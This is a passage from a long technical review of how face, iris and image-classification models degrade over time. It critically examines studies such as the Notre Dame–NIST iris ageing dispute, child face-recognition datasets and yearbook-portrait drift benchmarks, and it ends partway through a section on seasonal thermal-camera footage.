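The table cannot establish that enrolment at 3 to 5 is worse in the long run than enrolment at 5.5 to 7. The paper highlights the difference (36.9% against 19.8%), but with 20 and 43 children in the two groups, it could be due to chance. The rise after four years is better supported because it appears in every row with at least 41 children in each cell, though some children appear in more than one row.

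The size of the rise in the last column is less certain for another reason. The column covers gaps of at least 6.5 years, and the collection ended in November 2023, so the first photographs must date from 2016 or early 2017. If those first sessions produced poorer pictures, the poorer quality caused part of the rise that seems to come from growth.

### Being young and growing older

The effects of age and elapsed time are easy to confuse. *Automated Facial Age Estimation* (Ngan and Grother, 2014), an early NIST analysis of visa photographs, found that younger people were harder to recognise and called this effect larger than other drivers of accuracy. But the average gap between photographs was 3.9 years for children aged 9 to 13 and only 2.0 years for adults aged 20 to 30, so some of the difference between these groups came from the longer gap between the children's photographs.

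The YFA table allows a cleaner comparison of age groups because the time since enrolment is roughly constant within each column. Within two years of enrolment, the failure rate is 2.2% for the youngest group and 0.3% for the oldest. Between 2.5 and 4 years after enrolment, the rate shows no pattern by age. In every age group, the rate rises by 10 to 13 percentage points by the third column. So from about the age of three, elapsed time matters much more than age at enrolment.

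Below age three, the order seems to reverse. For *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers photographed 30 children in up to seven sessions over two years. These are the false non-match rates for MagFace, the best overall of the four algorithms they tested, again at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Time since enrolment | Enrolled at 0 to 6 months | Enrolled at 1 to 1.5 years | Enrolled at 2.5 to 3 years |
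|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 months | 69.3% | 56.7% | 35.3% |
| 8 to 12 months | 74.7% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| 20 to 24 months | 85.1% | 70.5% | 48.9% |

Enrolling a child at two and a half instead of in the first six months lowers the failure rate by 34 to 39 percentage points. Waiting another 20 months before comparing the photos raises it by 14 to 16 points. Some of the failures must come from the photos themselves, since the children were often crying or moving, and over 90% of pairs from the same session matched.

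I trust the direction of the age effect but not its exact size. The thirty children are spread over six age groups, about five per group, so the individual percentages could be far off. The age labels are also puzzling, because Hossain and colleagues describe the collection as covering ages 0 to 3, yet a child enrolled at two and a half would be over four by the last session.

Ngan and Grother give two reasons why older people are easier to recognize: photographs of the same person resemble each other more, and older people are easier to tell apart from others. Neither a single threshold nor a table of false non-matches captures the second reason. In his 2026 slides, Grother quotes Apple's warning that Face ID is more likely to accept the wrong person among children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. If young children in the YFA collection also produced more false matches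 than average, a fair threshold for them would be stricter, and they would fail to match more often than the table suggests.

### How much newer algorithms help

For photographs taken up to three years apart, better algorithms have closed much of the gap, at least when the photographs are good. Singh and colleagues list earlier results from the first three years of the YFA collection, all at a false match rate of 0.1%. At the longest interval, a version of FaceNet accepted 76.0% of same-child pairs, ArcFace 81.1% and MagFace 94.9%. Deb and colleagues measured only 59.8% with their version of FaceNet after the same interval, which suggests that the photographs or the children also made a large difference.

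Retraining can lower the errors further. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) trained MagFace on four-fifths of the YFA children and tested it on the rest. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal.

| Training | Equal error rate at 6 months | At 36 months |
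|---|---|---|
| MagFace as released | 1.18% | 2.49% |
| Retrained on real children | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Retrained on real and synthetic children | 0.07% | 0.98% |

Adding 3,500 computer-generated faces to the real ones cut the error at three years by almost half. It did less to slow the decline, since the error rate still rose by 0.91 points between 6 and 36 months, compared with 1.10 after retraining on real children alone. It is also unclear why the added faces helped. Hossain and Schuckers attribute the gain to synthetic pictures that vary a child's appearance while preserving identity, but they discarded any picture that closely resembled a real child in the training set. These rates are not comparable with those in the earlier tables, because the threshold changes with each time gap and, where the rate is 2.49%, allows about 25 times as many false matches as the 0.1% used there.

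Hossain and colleagues tried a different kind of retraining on pictures of toddlers, penalising the algorithm for encoding the session a picture came from. For children enrolled at age 2.5 to 3, acceptance after 20 to 24 months rose from 51.1% to 63.6%. But they tested the retrained version on a fifth of their 30 children, and the 51.1% comes from their main table, so the two figures may cover different children.

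Neither 2026 study goes beyond three years or tests a current commercial product, and the evidence on longer gaps conflicts. Singh and colleagues cite work by Chandaliya, Akhtar and Nain (2022) on a collection of 7,473 Indian children, in which ArcFace accepted 98.3% of pairs six years apart and a commercial algorithm accepted 99.0%. ArcFace did worse than that on the YFA collection after only three years. Singh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity or the mix of ages could explain the difference, but nobody has separated the two effects. Until someone tests the same current algorithms on both collections, it is unclear whether the steep loss after four years applies to growing children in general or is partly specific to one group of American schoolchildren.

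### How long a child's passport should last

A US passport lasts ten years if the holder was 16 or older when it was issued, and five years otherwise. Ngan and Grother sketched how an agency could derive such age-dependent limits from data. The agency would plot the average score for each enrolment age and elapsed time, mark the threshold, and schedule renewal before the score for that age falls below it. They used dummy values, but an agency can use the YFA table instead if it works with error rates rather than scores.

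If the agency tolerates a false non-match rate of 5%, the table suggests renewal after about four years for anyone enrolled between 3 and 13, because every age group meets that rate at 2.5 to 4 years and fails it at 4.5 to 6. If journeys are spread evenly over the life of the passport, the average rate would be about 5% with a five-year limit. With a ten-year limit it would be at least 15%, even if the losses stopped growing after the eighth year. The data therefore support a much shorter term for children than for adults, and at this tolerance they slightly favour four years over five. A stricter threshold would shorten the term, since tightening the false match rate to 0.01% raised MagFace's overall false non-match rate on the collection from 4.5% to 17.7%.

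The case for one rule covering everyone under 16 is weaker. Renewal does little good for babies, because MagFace rejected 69% of the youngest infants within four months of enrolment. An automatic gate would need a different check for babies, such as an officer who also looks at the parents' documents. The YFA table has no row for children enrolled after 13, so it cannot show whether a photograph taken at 16 remains usable for ten years.

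## Iris recognition, where two groups measured ageing and disagreed

The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, has a fine texture that differs from eye to eye. An iris system photographs the eye in infrared light, encodes the texture as a string of bits and compares it with a stored string. The score is the Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ, so, unlike with the face scores above, a lower score means a better match. Engineers long assumed that the texture did not age. In a 1994 patent, John Daugman, who invented the algorithm behind the border system discussed below, called the texture "essentially immutable over a person's life". Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and at NIST later tested that claim and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they collected and filtered their data differently.

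### Four years of images at Notre Dame

Baker, Flynn and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse*, used 6,797 images of 46 irises from 23 people, collected over about four years. They compared image pairs taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart. At a fixed threshold, the false reject rate (another name for the false non-match rate) was about 50% higher for the pairs taken further apart. All three algorithms showed an increase, though its size varied with the threshold. Scores between different people's eyes hardly changed.

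Kevin Bowyer, one of the study's four authors, then worked with Sam Fenker on a second collection, made with a newer camera from 2008 to 2011. They reported that the false non-match rate rose by 153% over three years. Biometric Update's *New study shows iris recognition is not infallible* quotes Bowyer's conclusion that the idea of "a single enrollment for life" was wrong. *IREX VI*, NIST's 2013 report on the question by Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, gives the underlying rates as 9.6% for images from the same term and 24.3% for images three years apart. The system rejected almost one pair in ten from the same term, so it had problems other than ageing.

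Both studies also involved few people. Tabassi and colleagues retested the older collection with the threshold set so that 2% of same-eye comparisons failed. With three algorithms, including one from the original study, almost all the failures came from a single volunteer. Although the collection yields more than a million same-eye comparisons, one person could have produced much of the 50% rise at that threshold.

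### Half a million eyes at the border

Tabassi and colleagues based their own estimate on records from NEXUS, a Canadian programme in which frequent travellers pay to enrol and identify themselves to an iris camera at the airport. The logs cover November 2007 to 2012 and contain 5.7 million scores from about 350,000 people, some of whom had enrolled up to nine years earlier. The recognition algorithm stayed the same throughout. NIST received the scores, dates and pupil measurements, but no images.

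The team fitted a mixed-effects model, the type that Michigan State researchers later applied to mugshots, with extra terms for pupil size and for left or right eye. Their best estimate, from 7,876 eyes with at least 40 logged crossings over at least four years, is that the average score rose by 0.0000008 (± 0.0000002) a day. The table compares this with the rates for Notre Dame's data that Bowyer calculated in *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, his slides for a 2014 NIST conference.

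| Data and model | Rise in score per day | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame, elapsed time only | 0.000035 | 0.128 |
| Notre Dame, elapsed time and pupil difference | 0.000014 | 0.051 |
| NEXUS, enrolled on the older camera (highest estimate) | 0.000003 | 0.011 |
| NEXUS, enrolled on the newer camera | 0.0000008 | 0.003 |

Eyes enrolled on the newer camera had an average score of 0.147, and the system accepted scores up to about 0.27. The average eye would take just under ten years to cross that limit at the rate in the first row, and more than 400 years at the rate in the last row.

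An average can hide a few eyes that age quickly, so Tabassi and colleagues also tested each eye separately, comparing the later half of its scores with the earlier half. Among eyes enrolled on the newer camera, 1.1% had significantly higher scores in the later half. Chance alone would produce 1% at the significance level they used.

The estimate depends on which travellers the team included. Among all eyes that were enrolled on the newer camera and had at least five logged crossings, scores improved slightly with time, probably because of practice. People who used the system more than once a month averaged a better score (0.129) than those who used it once a year or less (0.154), and the team thinks frequent travellers learn to open their eyes wide and hold still. This learning can offset a small ageing effect in the early years.

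### Failures missing from the logs

The border system recorded a score only when it recognised the traveller. In January 2014 the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging* argued that this makes the ageing estimate too low, because the worst scores are missing. Bowyer and Ortiz (2015) made the same argument in a journal paper, *Critical examination of the IREX VI results*. The NIST team also deleted about 43,000 scores, everything above 0.27, to keep the cut-off the same throughout. The border agency had tightened its threshold from about 0.280 to 0.270 as the database grew, so only the early logs could contain scores above 0.270.

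In an invented example, one traveller's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, and their average rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The share of attempts above the 0.27 cut-off, which fail and are not logged, rises from 1% to 25%. The average of the logged scores rises from 0.199 to 0.237. An analyst with only the logs would see about three-quarters of the increase in the average score and none of the failures.

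Grother, Matey and Quinn defend the report with essentially this argument in a 2015 reply that shares the report's main title, *IREX VI*. Someone whose iris was ageing would show a rising trend before their last successful crossing. Bowyer and Ortiz had themselves found that cutting off Notre Dame's data at 0.27 lowered the slope only from 0.000035 to 0.000030 a day. A bias of about 15% would barely change NIST's estimate. They add that they know of no established method that combines a mixed-effects model with a correction for truncated scores.

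This answer is good for slow change but weaker for an eye that changes suddenly, through disease or surgery, because no trend would come first. It also leaves out travellers who gave up and went back to the ordinary queue. The best estimate uses 1.5% of the eyes in the logs, each of which the system had recognised at least 40 times. This creates survivorship bias, because the people who stay in the data are the ones the system works for, and the logs don't show how many left because it had stopped working for them.

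A second NIST collection partly fills the gap, because the team matched stored images and could count misses. It covers 622,464 people, some enrolled for access to secure sites and others detained in military operations. The miss rate did not rise over about five years for any of five algorithms. Tabassi and colleagues give this result little weight because cameras, locations and procedures changed in ways they couldn't trace.

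The logs also mixed first, second and later attempts without labelling them. Bowyer argues that a traveller who fails once may open their eyes wider on the next attempt, and the log keeps only the good score that follows. Grother and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether an iris can still match, and that a poor first attempt is irrelevant if the next one succeeds seconds later. They mostly accept that an ageing eye would need more of these careful attempts, though they would expect its scores to rise as well. NIST obtained the attempt numbers only in 2015. The numbers matter to a border agency either way, because travellers who need three attempts instead of one hold up the queue even if they all get through.

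### Pupils that narrowed in 2010

When a pupil widens, it squeezes the iris into a thinner ring. Iris recognition algorithms rescale the ring as if the tissue stretched evenly, which it does not, so two pictures of the same eye match less well when the pupils differ in size. Pupils change size within seconds or hours in response to light, tiredness and drugs, and they also shrink slowly over decades.

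Baker and colleagues had considered differences in pupil size and dismissed them as an explanation, because across their 46 eyes the change in average pupil difference correlated only weakly with the change in average score. Tabassi and colleagues object that averaging hides the individual pairs with very different pupils, which are the ones that score badly. For the newer collection, Fenker and Bowyer had excluded pairs of images in which the ratio of pupil radius to iris radius differed by more than 0.1. Among the 40 people photographed in both 2008 and 2010, this rule removed only 65 of the 2,097 images in the two-year comparison.

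The dates are a better clue than either calculation. The volunteers' pupils were widest in 2009 and narrowest in 2010. Tabassi and colleagues split the comparisons by year and found that scores for 2008 against 2009 were close to those for images from the same term. Comparisons of 2009 with 2010 failed about as often as comparisons of 2008 with 2010. Steady ageing would have made matching worse by a similar amount each year, so something else must have changed between the 2009 and 2010 sessions.

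The team then estimated how strongly each eye's score depended on the pupil difference and subtracted that effect. This correction removed most of the effect of time in the newer collection but worked less well in the older one, which Baker and colleagues had used.

The team left elapsed time out of the fit, so if the irises had aged while the pupils were narrowing, this correction would have removed some of the ageing too. Bowyer's fit includes both elapsed time and pupil difference, and its slope for time falls by 60% but does not reach zero. However, his equation treats all the volunteers as one group and assumes that scores rise in proportion to the pupil difference. In the NEXUS data, very small and very large pupils raise the score even when the two images match in pupil size. Neither calculation can cleanly isolate a change in the iris from pictures taken under such variable conditions.

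Bowyer raised the same problem against the NEXUS estimate: if pupils narrow with age, the model may attribute an effect of elapsed time to pupil size. Here, Grother and colleagues could settle the question with data. They found that pupil size fell by 0.014 per decade, while a single eye's pupil varied by 0.047 from one crossing to another. They measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in pupil size that elapsed time explains. A value of 1 means no overlap, and the average was 1.017. When they dropped pupil size from the model, the estimated ageing rate fell from 0.000001 a day to practically zero, so including it had made the ageing estimate larger.

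They also found that pupil size changed with the seasons, following the length of the day. The swing to either side of the average was as large as almost five years of gradual narrowing.

### A new camera in 2007

NEXUS enrolled travellers with an LG camera until mid-2007 and with a Panasonic camera after that. Every crossing in the logs used the Panasonic, so travellers enrolled on the LG had their enrolment and crossing images taken by different cameras. Tabassi and colleagues estimate that this raised these travellers' scores by about 0.05, more than ten times the change they project from a decade of ageing.

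The oldest enrolments all came from the LG, so anyone who ignored the camera would mistake this step for ageing. On average, the last logged crossing came 1,987 days after enrolment for LG eyes and 614 days after for Panasonic eyes. The average scores were 0.191 for LG eyes and 0.147 for Panasonic eyes. A straight line through those two points rises by 0.000032 a day, which is about 40 times NIST's estimate and close to the rate Bowyer found in Notre Dame's data. The difference between the cameras accounts for most or all of that rise.

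The NIST team avoided this problem by fitting a separate model for each enrolment camera. Even so, scores rose three to four times as fast for eyes enrolled on the LG. The LG's age can't explain this, since that camera took only the first picture. If the model measured only changes in the eye, the enrolment camera should not affect the rate, so even the small NEXUS rates probably include effects other than changes in the iris. Tabassi and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference and called for further work.

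### Where the exchange left the question

Some of the disagreement was about definitions. The international standard for biometric testing defines template ageing as an increase in error rates caused by time-related changes in the body, in how people present it or in the sensor. Tabassi and colleagues counted only irreversible changes to a healthy iris or the tissue near it, and Grother and colleagues agree that the definitions differ. An agency forecasting how many travellers its gates will turn away next year needs the broad definition, because a failing lamp can also cause rejections. The narrow definition is useful for finding out whether changes in the iris itself limit how long an enrolled image can last.

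In 2014 Bowyer called for NIST's report to be withdrawn and redone. NIST replied a year later, urging readers to disregard Notre Dame's ageing results in any discussion of permanence. Other work up to 2015 mostly supports NIST on the narrow question. Mehrotra and co-workers re-analysed Notre Dame's images in 2013 and attributed the extra rejections mainly to blur, noise, eyelids and pupil size. MITRE, a US research organisation, used operational images and two algorithms and found no steady worsening with time. Grother and colleagues, who argue NIST's side of the dispute, list three more groups that found an effect but allowed that pupils or other conditions might explain it.

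The NEXUS data make rapid ageing across the whole population very unlikely. The objection about pupil size does not hold for those data, and the missing scores would change the conclusion only if they biased the estimate far more than they did in Notre Dame's own test. It is still unknown how many people the system stopped recognising, or whether the number of attempts rose.

### What a longitudinal test has to record

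A system's owner can prevent most of these arguments by changing what the system logs. The log should include every attempt, successful or not, with its score, its number in the sequence and the threshold in force. Recording the score may require a change to the software, because the border system stopped each comparison as soon as the score was certain to exceed the threshold. The owner also needs to record who stops using the system and, where possible, why. Keeping the images would let a later team remeasure pupils and eyelids or run a newer algorithm, neither of which NIST could do with the NEXUS logs.

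The sensor should stay the same for the whole test. If it has to change, the team can photograph the same people on both devices on the same day to measure the effect of the change directly. Tabassi and colleagues also recommend using head rests and calibrated lighting, and plotting conditions such as pupil size against the calendar date. A plot against elapsed time alone would have mixed the 2008–2009 pairs with the 2009–2010 pairs and hidden the change in pupil size in the Notre Dame data.

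Their advice to discard outright recognition failures suits a study of the iris, because a blink or a blurred picture gives no information about iris texture. In a test of a deployed system, the same rule would remove the errors that the owner most needs to count. The owner should report failures separately from the trend in scores. To calculate the uncertainty of either, the owner should resample by person, keeping each person's data together, so that one volunteer whose eyes are hard to recognise is not mistaken for a general decline.

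## Yearbook portraits and other dated image collections

Yearbook portraits have become a standard way to study how a vision model loses accuracy as its training data get older. Hairstyles, cameras and the mix of students keep changing after the training data end, but high-school seniors are about the same age whatever year they graduate. A model that classifies the portraits as male or female also doesn't compare students with earlier pictures of themselves, so neither a student's age nor the time between pictures can explain a loss of accuracy.

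### A century of school portraits

For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) gathered 949 scanned yearbooks from American high schools. They kept only the students who faced the camera, which left 37,921 portraits from 115 schools in 26 states, dated 1905 to 2013. A simple classifier labelled each portrait male or female, and crowd workers decided the difficult cases. The labels are therefore based on how students looked to a classifier or a crowd worker. If the labelling was less reliable for some hairstyles, some of a later model's apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

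Ginosar and colleagues used an algorithm to find the women's hairstyles most typical of each decade, including finger waves in the 1930s, "winged" flips in the 1960s, and perms and bangs in the 1980s and 1990s. Smiles widened quickly until the 1950s, shrank in the 1960s and then widened again. The team also trained a network to predict the year of a woman's portrait from 83 possible years. It was exactly right 11.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance, and half its predictions were within four years of the correct one. A photographer's or scanner's quirks could also reveal the date, so the team kept training and test pictures from the same school at least ten years apart.

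Input drift in the collection is therefore strong, and it comes partly from changes in fashion and partly from changes in who was photographed. Fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, and almost 50% did by the end of the 1960s. The schools also left out most African Americans until the middle of the century.

### Training up to 1970

The best-known accuracy figures come from Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a set of benchmarks for changes over time. They shrank the portraits to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels and trained a small neural network on the years 1930 to 1970. Its accuracy was 97.99% on held-out portraits from the same years and 79.50% on portraits from later years, up to 2013. In the worst of the later years, accuracy was 63.09%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

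This loss of 18.5 points is large partly because Yao and colleagues tried a range of split dates and kept the one with the biggest gap. They also included a collection in the benchmark only if accuracy fell substantially, and they left out a weather collection because it showed no clear gap. Because of this selection, their results show that large losses happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

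To check whether the later portraits were harder to classify, the team trained the same kind of network on portraits from all years, and it scored 94.57% on the later ones. By that measure, about 3 points of the loss come from harder pictures and 15 from the original network never having seen the later decades. However, the later test set included every portrait from those years, so unless the team removed the ones it had used for training, 94.57% is too high and the 15 points are an overestimate.

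Accuracy did not fall steadily either. It was higher in 1991–1996 than in 1981–1986, although the model was ten years older. Someone who re-tested the model in 1985 and extrapolated linearly would have predicted far too much decay by 1995.

### How to read a drift matrix

A drift matrix gives results for every possible split date, while a single split covers only one. The researcher divides the timeline into periods and trains one model on the first period, another on the first two, and so on. They then test every model on every period. In this invented example, each cell gives one model's accuracy on one period.

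| Trained on | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Periods 1 and 2 | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Periods 1 to 3 | 90% | 92% | 94% |

Holzinger and Colletti summarise such a matrix with three numbers. The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, where a model meets held-out pictures from the last period in its training data: (92 + 93 + 94)/3 = 93%. The future score is the average of the cells to the right of the diagonal, where the pictures are newer than the training data: (84 + 74 + 85)/3 = 81%. The decay is the difference between the two scores, 12 points. Neither average includes the cells to the left of the diagonal, which show how well each model still handles older pictures.

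The decay combines accuracy losses over short and long gaps. In the example, models one period old average 84.5%, a loss of 8.5 points, while the only model two periods old scores 74%, a loss of 19 points. With K periods, the average gap in the future score is (K + 1)/3 periods, so a longer timeline will usually produce a larger decay even if accuracy falls at the same rate.

Periods also differ in difficulty, so it is useful to read down a column, which compares models on the same pictures. On period 3, the oldest model scores 74% and the newest 94%, so keeping the model updated would have raised its score by 20 points. That gain includes the benefit of more training data, because each new model learns from all earlier periods as well as the latest one.

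### Twenty-one models on the same portraits

Holzinger and Colletti built drift matrices for 21 models in July 2026, using 104 one-year periods. They trained twelve models on the portraits alone, in three sizes of each of four types. The types were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which treat a picture as a plain list of pixels; convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect small patterns anywhere in the picture; residual networks, which are CNNs with shortcuts between layers; and vision transformers, which compare patches of the picture with one another. The other nine models were frozen encoders, networks that other groups had already trained on large image collections. For these, they trained only a final layer on the portraits. All results are averages over five training runs.

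The table shows eight of the 21 models. The first column is the sum of the future score and the decay, both listed in the paper. The last column is the decay divided by how far the model originally scored above 50%, the score for guessing.

| Model | In-distribution score | Future score | Decay | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
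| CNN, medium | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% |
| Residual network, large | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| MLP, large | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| ViT-S16, frozen | 72.2% | 61.8% | 10.4 | 47% |
| MLP, small | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The paper's text reports accuracy of about 92.8% for the two convolutional networks, slightly above these sums. For the small MLP, it reports an in-distribution score of about 69.3% and a "starting accuracy" of 62.3%, but the paper's table shows that 62.3% is the future score.

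The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, while the convolutional and residual networks lost 12.3 to 13.9. Holzinger and Colletti argue that a convolutional network finds the sharp local details that best separate men from women in a given period, and that those details are the first to lose their meaning when styles change. They think frozen encoders use coarser features that last longer. As evidence, they offer saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the output. With training data through 1970, the maps for the large convolutional network were concentrated on the eyes, while those for the large MLP were spread over the whole frame.

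A simpler explanation fits the numbers at least as well: a model close to guessing has less accuracy to lose. As a share of their original margin over guessing, eight of the nine frozen encoders lost more (39% to 50%) than any convolutional network (32% to 33%). The large MLP has no built-in preference for local details, yet it lost 12.2 points, almost the same as a small convolutional network of similar accuracy. The saliency maps don't settle the matter either, because they show that the network responded to the eyes but not that eyes changed more over the century than hair did. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cues responsible.

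The advantage of frozen encoders also depends on when training stopped. The next table shows how average accuracy changed from the last training year to all later years.

| Type of model | Trained through 1944 | Trained through 1978 | Trained through 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | −16.7 | +5.3 | +6.4 |
| Residual | −16.2 | +1.4 | +7.1 |
| MLP | −12.4 | +4.8 | +5.3 |
| Vision transformer | −20.3 | +5.9 | +8.4 |
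| Frozen encoder | −21.4 | +4.4 | +6.1 |

Among models trained through 1944, those with frozen encoders declined the most, even though the encoders were built decades later from collections that include modern pictures. When training ran through 1978 or 2012, every type of model did better on later years than on its last training year. The models can't have improved, so the later portraits must have been easier on average, or the last training year unusually hard.

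Some of these swings are probably chance. The scores for 2012 are consistent with a test set of only 38 portraits, where each portrait changes a model's score by 2.6 points. All 21 models were tested on the same 38, so a few unusual pictures would shift the scores of every type of model in the same direction. The scores for 1905 are all multiples of ten, as they would be if they were averaged over five runs on two test portraits.

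The earliest years also affect the paper's curves of accuracy against model age, which end near 50% for the longest gaps. Only models from the start of the timeline can be a hundred years old, and those were trained on very few portraits. The models trained only on 1905 were already close to guessing on portraits from that year, so the low accuracy at the longest gaps doesn't show that a century made the models useless.

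Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge several limits. They did not match the types of model in size, and the smallest MLP, convolutional and residual networks decayed less than their larger versions, so size may explain some of the differences. They ran no significance tests and advise readers to look at broad patterns instead of exact rankings. The portraits are also only 32 by 32 pixels, a ninth of the pixels in the original 96-by-96 files, which may hold back encoders trained on sharper images.

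### Satellite photographs and pictures from the web

Yao and colleagues also tested a model that classifies satellite photographs into 62 types of land use, such as park or residential area. Their paper gives conflicting dates for the split, but its image counts match training on 2002–2012 and testing on 2013–2017. Accuracy fell from 58.07% in the earlier period to 54.07% in the later one, with 46.00% in the worst year. A model trained on all years scored 57.80% on the later photographs, so nearly all the loss came from the lack of recent training data. Accuracy generally declined over time, unlike in the yearbook test. The loss was much smaller than for the portraits, but it built up over five years instead of 43.

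Web pictures change in subject as well as style. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) studies CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and their captions. It dates 12.7 billion image–caption pairs from 2014–2022 by when a web crawler first found them, so an old photograph first found in 2021 counts as 2021. It then compares OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data end in 2020, with models trained on newer data.

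The gap depended on the subject. The OpenAI models were about 8% less accurate than the newer ones at matching pictures from 2021–2022 with their captions, and further behind when the captions mentioned COVID-19. The gap in naming common objects was only about 1% on average, though it was about 4% for motor vehicles. The two groups held up equally well on pictures from the photo site Flickr. A model's overall score can therefore stay the same while its accuracy on one category falls.

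The 8% may overstate the effect of age. The newer models learned from crawls of the same web that supplied the test pictures, so they may have seen some of those pictures in training. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem in their own models by keeping the test pairs out of the training data. For each year, they trained a model from scratch on all the data up to that point and tested it on every year from 2016 to 2022. The right match came first in 58.6% of searches on a model's latest training year and in 41.8% of searches on later years. Some of this gap comes from differences between the test sets. The models scored even higher (64.3%) on years before their latest one, probably because the older searches were easier.

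Another collection, *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), sorts Flickr pictures from 2004 to 2014 by date and includes subjects such as computers, cameras and cosplay that changed visibly in that decade. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning, still uses it, divided into ten yearly tasks. The newest pictures in any of these collections date from 2022, which limits their use as evidence about current products.

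### Whether accuracy at launch predicts durability

Across the 21 models, the correlation between accuracy on the training period and accuracy on later years is above 0.99, and each extra point at launch was worth about three-quarters of a point later. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that accuracy on the training period does not predict robustness over time, and that the model with the best score at launch is often the least robust later. This is right if robustness means a small loss, but someone choosing a model cares more about how accurate it will be in service, which the launch score predicted well. The large convolutional network lost nearly twice as many points as the small MLP and was still 17 points more accurate on later years.

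The correlation is so high partly because the 21 models range from poor to good. Buyers usually choose between products that all did well at launch, so the *Wild-Time* results are more relevant to them. Yao and colleagues trained the same small network on yearbook portraits with 13 different methods. Accuracy ranged only from 95.4% to 98.5% on the training years, but from 76.7% to 84.3% on later years, and the correlation between the two is about 0.2. One method, CORAL-T, ranked second on the training years and third from last on the later ones.

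Models trained with the same method can perform differently on later years. Over three runs of ordinary training, the standard deviation was 1.4 points on the training years and 6.2 points on later years. Some of the differences between the 13 methods are therefore due to chance, and a developer who retrains a model with the same method and gets the same launch score can't assume that the new model will last as long as the previous one.

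Garg and colleagues found the same weakness in standard tests of models trained on web data. Some of their models scored similarly on fixed benchmarks but differed by more than 6 points on searches from 2021–2022. In another comparison, stricter filtering of the training data raised the average on fixed benchmarks by 6 points but lowered accuracy on the dated searches by more than 5. They suspect that the filter, which relied on existing CLIP models, favoured older pictures.

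A launch test can thus rule out a poor model, but it can't rank good ones by how much accuracy they will lose over time. To compare them, a buyer could ask each developer for a version trained only on data from before a certain date and test it on pictures taken since.

### A product replaced every two years

Few vision models will be used for forty years, so the next table adapts these results to shorter deployments by dividing each loss by the average time between the end of the training data and the test pictures.

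| Collection | Loss in points | Average gap in years | Points lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, split at 1970 | 18.5 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Yearbook, drift matrix, medium CNN | 13.9 | about 35 | 0.4 |
| Satellite land use | 4.0 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Web picture search | 16.8 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

At these rates, a yearbook model would lose between one and two points of accuracy over a two-year deployment, a satellite model nearly three, and a web search model about 13. These estimates are rough because they assume that accuracy falls at a constant rate, which it did not do on the yearbooks. The web search figure is also too high if the later searches were harder.

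A loss of accuracy over two years would be hard to detect from a single year of portraits. The collection has about 365 portraits a year, so a test set of 30% has a standard error of about 2.4 points at 93% accuracy. Averaging over many starting years would give a clearer answer. Holzinger and Colletti have published their matrices, so anyone can take the cells two years to the right of the diagonal and compare each with an up-to-date model's score on the same year.

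A century of yearbook portraits therefore gives little reason to re-test a two-year-old portrait model because of changing fashion alone. The portraits are weaker evidence about other products, because hair is an obvious cue for telling male from female portraits but may not matter when a border gate compares two pictures of the same person.

The web results show why a fixed schedule can still be a poor guide. Garg and colleagues noticed that pictures in the "mask" category had shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones. For a model trained in 2019, that change would have come within months, well before a two-year replacement was due. An owner who tests only at fixed intervals also needs a way to notice when the subject of the pictures changes between tests.

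## A fixed thermal camera across the seasons

Outdoor conditions change and then return, unlike ageing faces or outdated hairstyles. A fixed camera is the simplest way to measure how this affects a model, because the place and the device stay the same. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) describes footage from one thermal camera above the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, covering May to September 2020 and January to April 2021. The team kept two minutes of video from every half hour, 298 hours in all, and matched it with weather readings taken every ten minutes.

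### Why the weather changes the picture

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more of it, so a person is visible only if their skin and clothes differ in temperature from the background. *Descriptor LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset LYNRED MDS* (2026) notes that people tend to stand out because their internal temperature is about 36.6 °C, but their skin and clothes are cooler than that. People appear bright against dark ground on a cold night, but on a hot afternoon the paving can be warmer than a jacket, which reverses the contrast. At some point in between, the two temperatures match and the person almost disappears from the image.

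The type of camera adds a second effect. The Aalborg camera is a relative one, meaning it has no fixed temperature scale. Parola, Johansen and colleagues explain in *Meta-token Learning for Thermal Object Detection with Transformers* that such a camera periodically recalibrates itself to keep the temperature differences in the scene as visible as possible. The brightness of a jacket therefore depends on everything else in view. In an invented example, the camera gives the coldest surface a brightness of 0 and the warmest 255, and spaces the rest evenly.

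| | Winter night | Summer afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest and warmest surfaces | −10 °C and 25 °C | 15 °C and 50 °C |
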